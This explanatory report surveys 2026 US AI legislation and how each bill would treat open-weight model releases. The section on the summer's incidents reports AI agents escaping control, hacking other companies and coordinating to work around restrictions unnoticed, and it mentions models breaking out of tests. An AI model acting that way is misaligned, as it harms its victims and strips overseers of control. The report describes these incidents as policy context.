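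The most direct threat to open weights that summer came from the White House and had more to do with China than with AI safety. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models, an idea that grew out of talk about fighting Chinese AI. Masnick compares the arguments to those once used against TikTok.

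Nvidia organised an open letter in defence of open weights, and much of the AI industry backed it. Nvidia had a commercial interest in open weights, since it sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories. Their absence attracted so much attention that OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic did not.

By early September, Congress was considering legislation to compete with Chinese open-source models by promoting American ones and publicising the risks of using the Chinese ones, without banning any (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

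### The Senate negotiators' draft

Over the summer, several AI companies admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems. By mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

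The duty of care might be a greater obstacle for open-weight developers than the power to block. As with Gladstone's plan and California's SB 1047, much would depend on whether courts expected a developer to guard against changes other people make to its model.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further. They announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It is H.R. 10538 in the House. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe how it would work:

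1. A permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence takes effect.
2. All work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, pauses at once.
3. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence hires its staff and writes safety rules, and the pause ends when it has done both.
4. After that, a company needs a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It must submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment.

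Whether publishing weights needs permission therefore depends on whether it counts as public deployment. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to anyone who would "develop or deploy" superintelligence but does not mention open weights. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, S. 2938, explicitly included open-source release in its definition of deployment. Even without such a clause, the ordinary meaning of "deploy" favours including open-weight release, because a company that puts a model online for everyone has surely deployed it to the public. But a defendant could reply that American courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, so Congress would do well to include open-weight release explicitly.

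#### Which open models it would cover

The 10²⁵ threshold would cover a model like Llama 3.1 405B but not one like gpt-oss-120b or DeepSeek-V3. Whether it covered V4-Pro would again depend on which parameters officials counted.

These exemptions might not last. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the head of the new department could redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changed. If the department lowered the threshold during training, a developer planning an open release could start below it and finish above it.

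The definition of superintelligence could reach further still. According to the sponsors' summary, it includes a system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This wording is stricter for open models than for hosted ones, because the developer of a hosted model controls who can modify it. For an open model, officials would have to consider what anybody might do to it, including with methods not yet invented.

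"Match or exceed" is also a lower threshold than the word superintelligence suggests. One could already argue that the best models of late 2026 match people across a broad range of tasks. The definition in Stan's account of the bill text is stricter, because a system must beat people in most domains. The difference could determine whether the permanent ban applied to models already in use.

The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It could do that on a company's own servers, but not after people in other countries had downloaded the weights.

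#### The pause and finished models

The bill may leave a gap like the one in MIRI's draft treaty. An American company might finish training a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations the week before the bill became law. The pause would stop further development, but there would be no approval rules for deployment until the department wrote them. If the pause covered only development, the company could publish the weights before then, and would have a reason to do so quickly.

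If the pause also covered publication, the weights would stay private until the department was ready, which would require it to be fully staffed. A president who disliked the law could therefore prolong the pause by hiring slowly. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but nobody could say in advance how long the pause would last for the models it did cover.

#### Penalties

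People who violated or tried to evade the pause and the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the forced end of a company's legal existence. Individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten years, according to Wilkins. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, says the 20-year maximum would apply only in some cases, so some unapproved releases might not qualify.

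These penalties would fit open weights better than the daily fines in S. 2938. They apply to "any person or entity", which could include a leaker or someone who hosts a mirror, whereas S. 2938 covers only developers. They also apply to attempts, so prosecutors would not have to wait until the upload was complete. But this breadth could worry ordinary users, because re-hosting a model might count as deploying it and fine-tuning one might count as developing it. With an allowance like MIRI's for small amounts of further training, hobbyists would have known what they could safely do, but the sponsors' summary has nothing similar.

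Even some people who worry about superintelligence thought the bill went too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Casar said others, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would take effect without one.

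### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of one of two outcomes:

- more than $1 billion in damage
- death or serious injury for more than 50 people

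The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine companies and their models periodically. An evaluator that found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

An open-weight developer would not need permission under this draft, and officials would find it hard to stop a release, mainly because the risk must be "imminent". The danger from published weights often depends on what somebody does with them months later, so a model could be dangerous to publish even if the risk was not imminent at the time. Officials could block a hosted model once the risk became imminent, but by then it would be too late to stop the release of an open one.

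The third type of risk also fits open weights badly, because a user who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model defeats the developer's controls without the model evading anything. The 72-hour deadline also relies on the company still being able to recall the model. Published weights cannot be recalled, so an evaluation would have to finish before publication to be of much use.

AI safety advocates disliked the draft for similar reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. The June directive against Fable 5 supports this. The government acted because of one working exploit and a way to bypass the model's safeguards, which would hardly have met a test of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

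Anthropic said its leaked draft bill reflected policies it had supported publicly since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company promised within days to revise the draft.

### The SAFE AI Act

On 19 November the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. A discussion draft appeared by early December. The bill would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and be more open about their work, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Violators would face civil penalties but not prison.

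The sponsors of the discussion draft describe something weaker than the requirement for permission to publish models that critics say it would impose. Jacobs speaks of "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". An emergency power normally takes effect only when officials use it, so a developer could publish unless they intervened. Maloy's description is closer to the critics' account. She says companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems "go into wide use", with outsiders checking the work. That sounds like a duty to complete an evaluation before release, rather than to wait for an official's consent. A developer that published without an evaluation might have to pay a penalty.

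*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI draft with two rivals, Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. But according to Hashim and colleagues, only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring approval before a model's release. The critics' claim therefore fits Schiff's bill much better than the SAFE AI Act.

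#### How much the difference matters for open weights

The critics still have a point, because a power to block open weights works only before publication. To use it well, officials would need notice of each planned release and enough time to examine the model. A developer that has to give notice, hand over the model and wait may feel that it needs permission, even if the law doesn't call it that.

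The difference becomes clear when officials fall behind. Suppose developers plan to publish 100 covered models in a year, one of them dangerous, and officials finish reviewing only a random 80 in time.

| | Permit | Power to block |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the 20 unreviewed models | Stay private until officials finish | Go online |
| Safe models held up, on average | 19.8 | None |
| Chance that the dangerous model gets out unreviewed | None | 20% |

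The figures are invented, but they show why each side cares about the default. Under a permit system, a slow office mostly harms developers with safe models. If the same office instead had the power to block releases, it would let some models out unexamined, and officials could later correct that mistake only for hosted models.

An emergency power may also fail to stop publication when an evaluation is inconclusive, because officials might not be able to show a serious and immediate danger. A permit system could keep the weights private under the same uncertainty.

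#### State laws

The SAFE AI sponsors call their bill "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could pass stricter laws. Hashim and colleagues compared three bills, none of which would override stricter state laws, and they consider this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Senate negotiators' draft and Anthropic's draft would all have overridden at least some of these state laws.

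State laws could matter as much for open weights as the federal rules. A company can block users in one state from a hosted model, but it can't keep published weights out of that state, because someone elsewhere can download the file and send it anywhere. If California required a permit to make weights available to Californians, a cautious company might have to get one before publishing at all, even if federal law left it free to publish.

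### Do the large labs want to restrict open rivals?

Opponents of the bills revived the charge that closed developers want regulation because it would hurt open competitors. Bolt (2026) made it in *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, published on the conservative site Townhall in September. Masnick had made a version of it in July, in response to Anthropic's statement that it opposed a ban on open-weight models. He wrote in his headline that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good", which is another form of 1a3orn's test for a ban.

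Anthropic's draft bill is poor evidence that the company is trying to suppress open-weight rivals, because the power it proposes for blocking their models is so narrow. Anthropic is still the easiest company to suspect, since it has never released an open-weight model, didn't sign Nvidia's letter, and depends on selling access to closed models. The draft might also favour large companies, since labs may pay their own evaluators and a small open-weight developer would find that harder to afford.

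OpenAI's position is more mixed. It signed the letter and has published open weights, but it also supports federal rules for frontier models. Its blueprint for those rules includes tests for severe risks, outside audits and a check on models the government buys. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that these requirements rely on methods that do not exist yet. This is a particular problem for open weights, because testers would have to estimate what strangers could make the model do after release. Making an immature test a condition of release could keep weights private even if nobody intended a ban.

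Google later signed the letter too. Signing is easy, and both companies did so only after their absence had drawn news coverage. Their signatures show that they did not want the public to see them as opponents of open weights, but are weaker evidence of what their lobbyists ask for in private.

### Where the ideas came from

The Sanders–Casar bill looks a lot like the plans that safety groups had been publishing since 2023, but most of the shared features could have come from other sources.

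| Feature of the bill | Similar safety proposal | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Gladstone's example limit on training, PauseAI | EU's AI Act |
| Federal body that approves models | Gladstone, Center for AI Policy | Regulators of aircraft, medicines and reactors |
| Up to 20 years in prison | Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, with up to 25 | Laws on nuclear weapons, which the sponsors cite |
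| Pause, then rules | PauseAI, ControlAI | The companies' own promises to stop if their safeguards fell behind |
| International ban | ControlAI, MIRI, PauseAI | Arms-control treaties |

The wording of the central definition shows no sign of being copied from MIRI. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while the sponsors' summary requires only human-level ability across a broad range of them. Sanders and Casar name none of the groups in their announcement or summary. The Center for AI Policy, which had the most detailed bill to borrow from, had shut down more than a year earlier.

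Britain has a documented case of an advocacy group helping to write legislation on superintelligence. ControlAI drew up the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. It is a private member's bill, and few of those become law because Parliament gives them little time.

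The documented links to the American bills are looser. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally. Sanders also held a briefing for senators with AI experts in the week before the launch. Beyer said the SAFE AI sponsors were still seeking advice on their text from "experts and safety leaders", whom he did not name. These contacts probably influenced the bills' general direction, but they don't show who wrote which clause.

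#### The summer's incidents

The sponsors attribute their timing to events in July and August. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies. In the worst case, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents sent each other tens of thousands of messages while working around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) identifies this as the attack on Hugging Face. Jacobs gave a similar reason for the SAFE AI Act, complaining that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests.

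The dates support this explanation. Obernolte and Trahan's draft, written before the incidents, relied on audits, while most later texts would let the government stop a model. Safety groups had asked for such a power for three years, but the Center for AI Policy's bills had found no sponsor. The groups may have made lawmakers more receptive, and their earlier work meant that ideas were ready when the incidents happened, but the incidents better explain why so many members acted within a few months. Elections also contributed, as Fortune reported that possible 2028 presidential candidates were hurrying to publish AI plans.

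However, the incidents have little bearing on publishing weights, because the agents were running inside their developers' own systems and nobody had downloaded them. They are evidence for closer supervision of development, and perhaps for a pause. Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known attack, is the main host of open models. This may partly explain why the sponsors' announcements hardly mention open weights. The announcement from Sanders' office comes closest to the older argument for a publication ban. It warns that AI has helped create new viruses and could be used to develop bioweapons, but it does not connect this to open models.

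### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these texts is law, and several are not yet formal bills.

| Text | Would publishing weights need federal permission? | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | No | Discussion draft, June |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No, but officials could block it | In negotiation, September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably, from 10²⁵ operations | Introduced, September |
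| Anthropic's draft | No, but officials could block it in rare cases | Company promised revisions, October |
| SAFE AI Act | Probably not, but officials could block it | Discussion draft, December |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably not, but officials could block it | Revised by December |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, for the models it covers | Introduced by early December |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will have the majority. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda "on day one", though Wilkins doubts whether moderate Democrats will agree. The SAFE AI Act already has a Republican sponsor, which should make it easier to pass than the Sanders–Casar bill.

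President Trump could veto any of these bills, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In practice, his administration has been less hands-off. Hashim and colleagues write that the White House's SI Force (short for "superintelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI) has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law.
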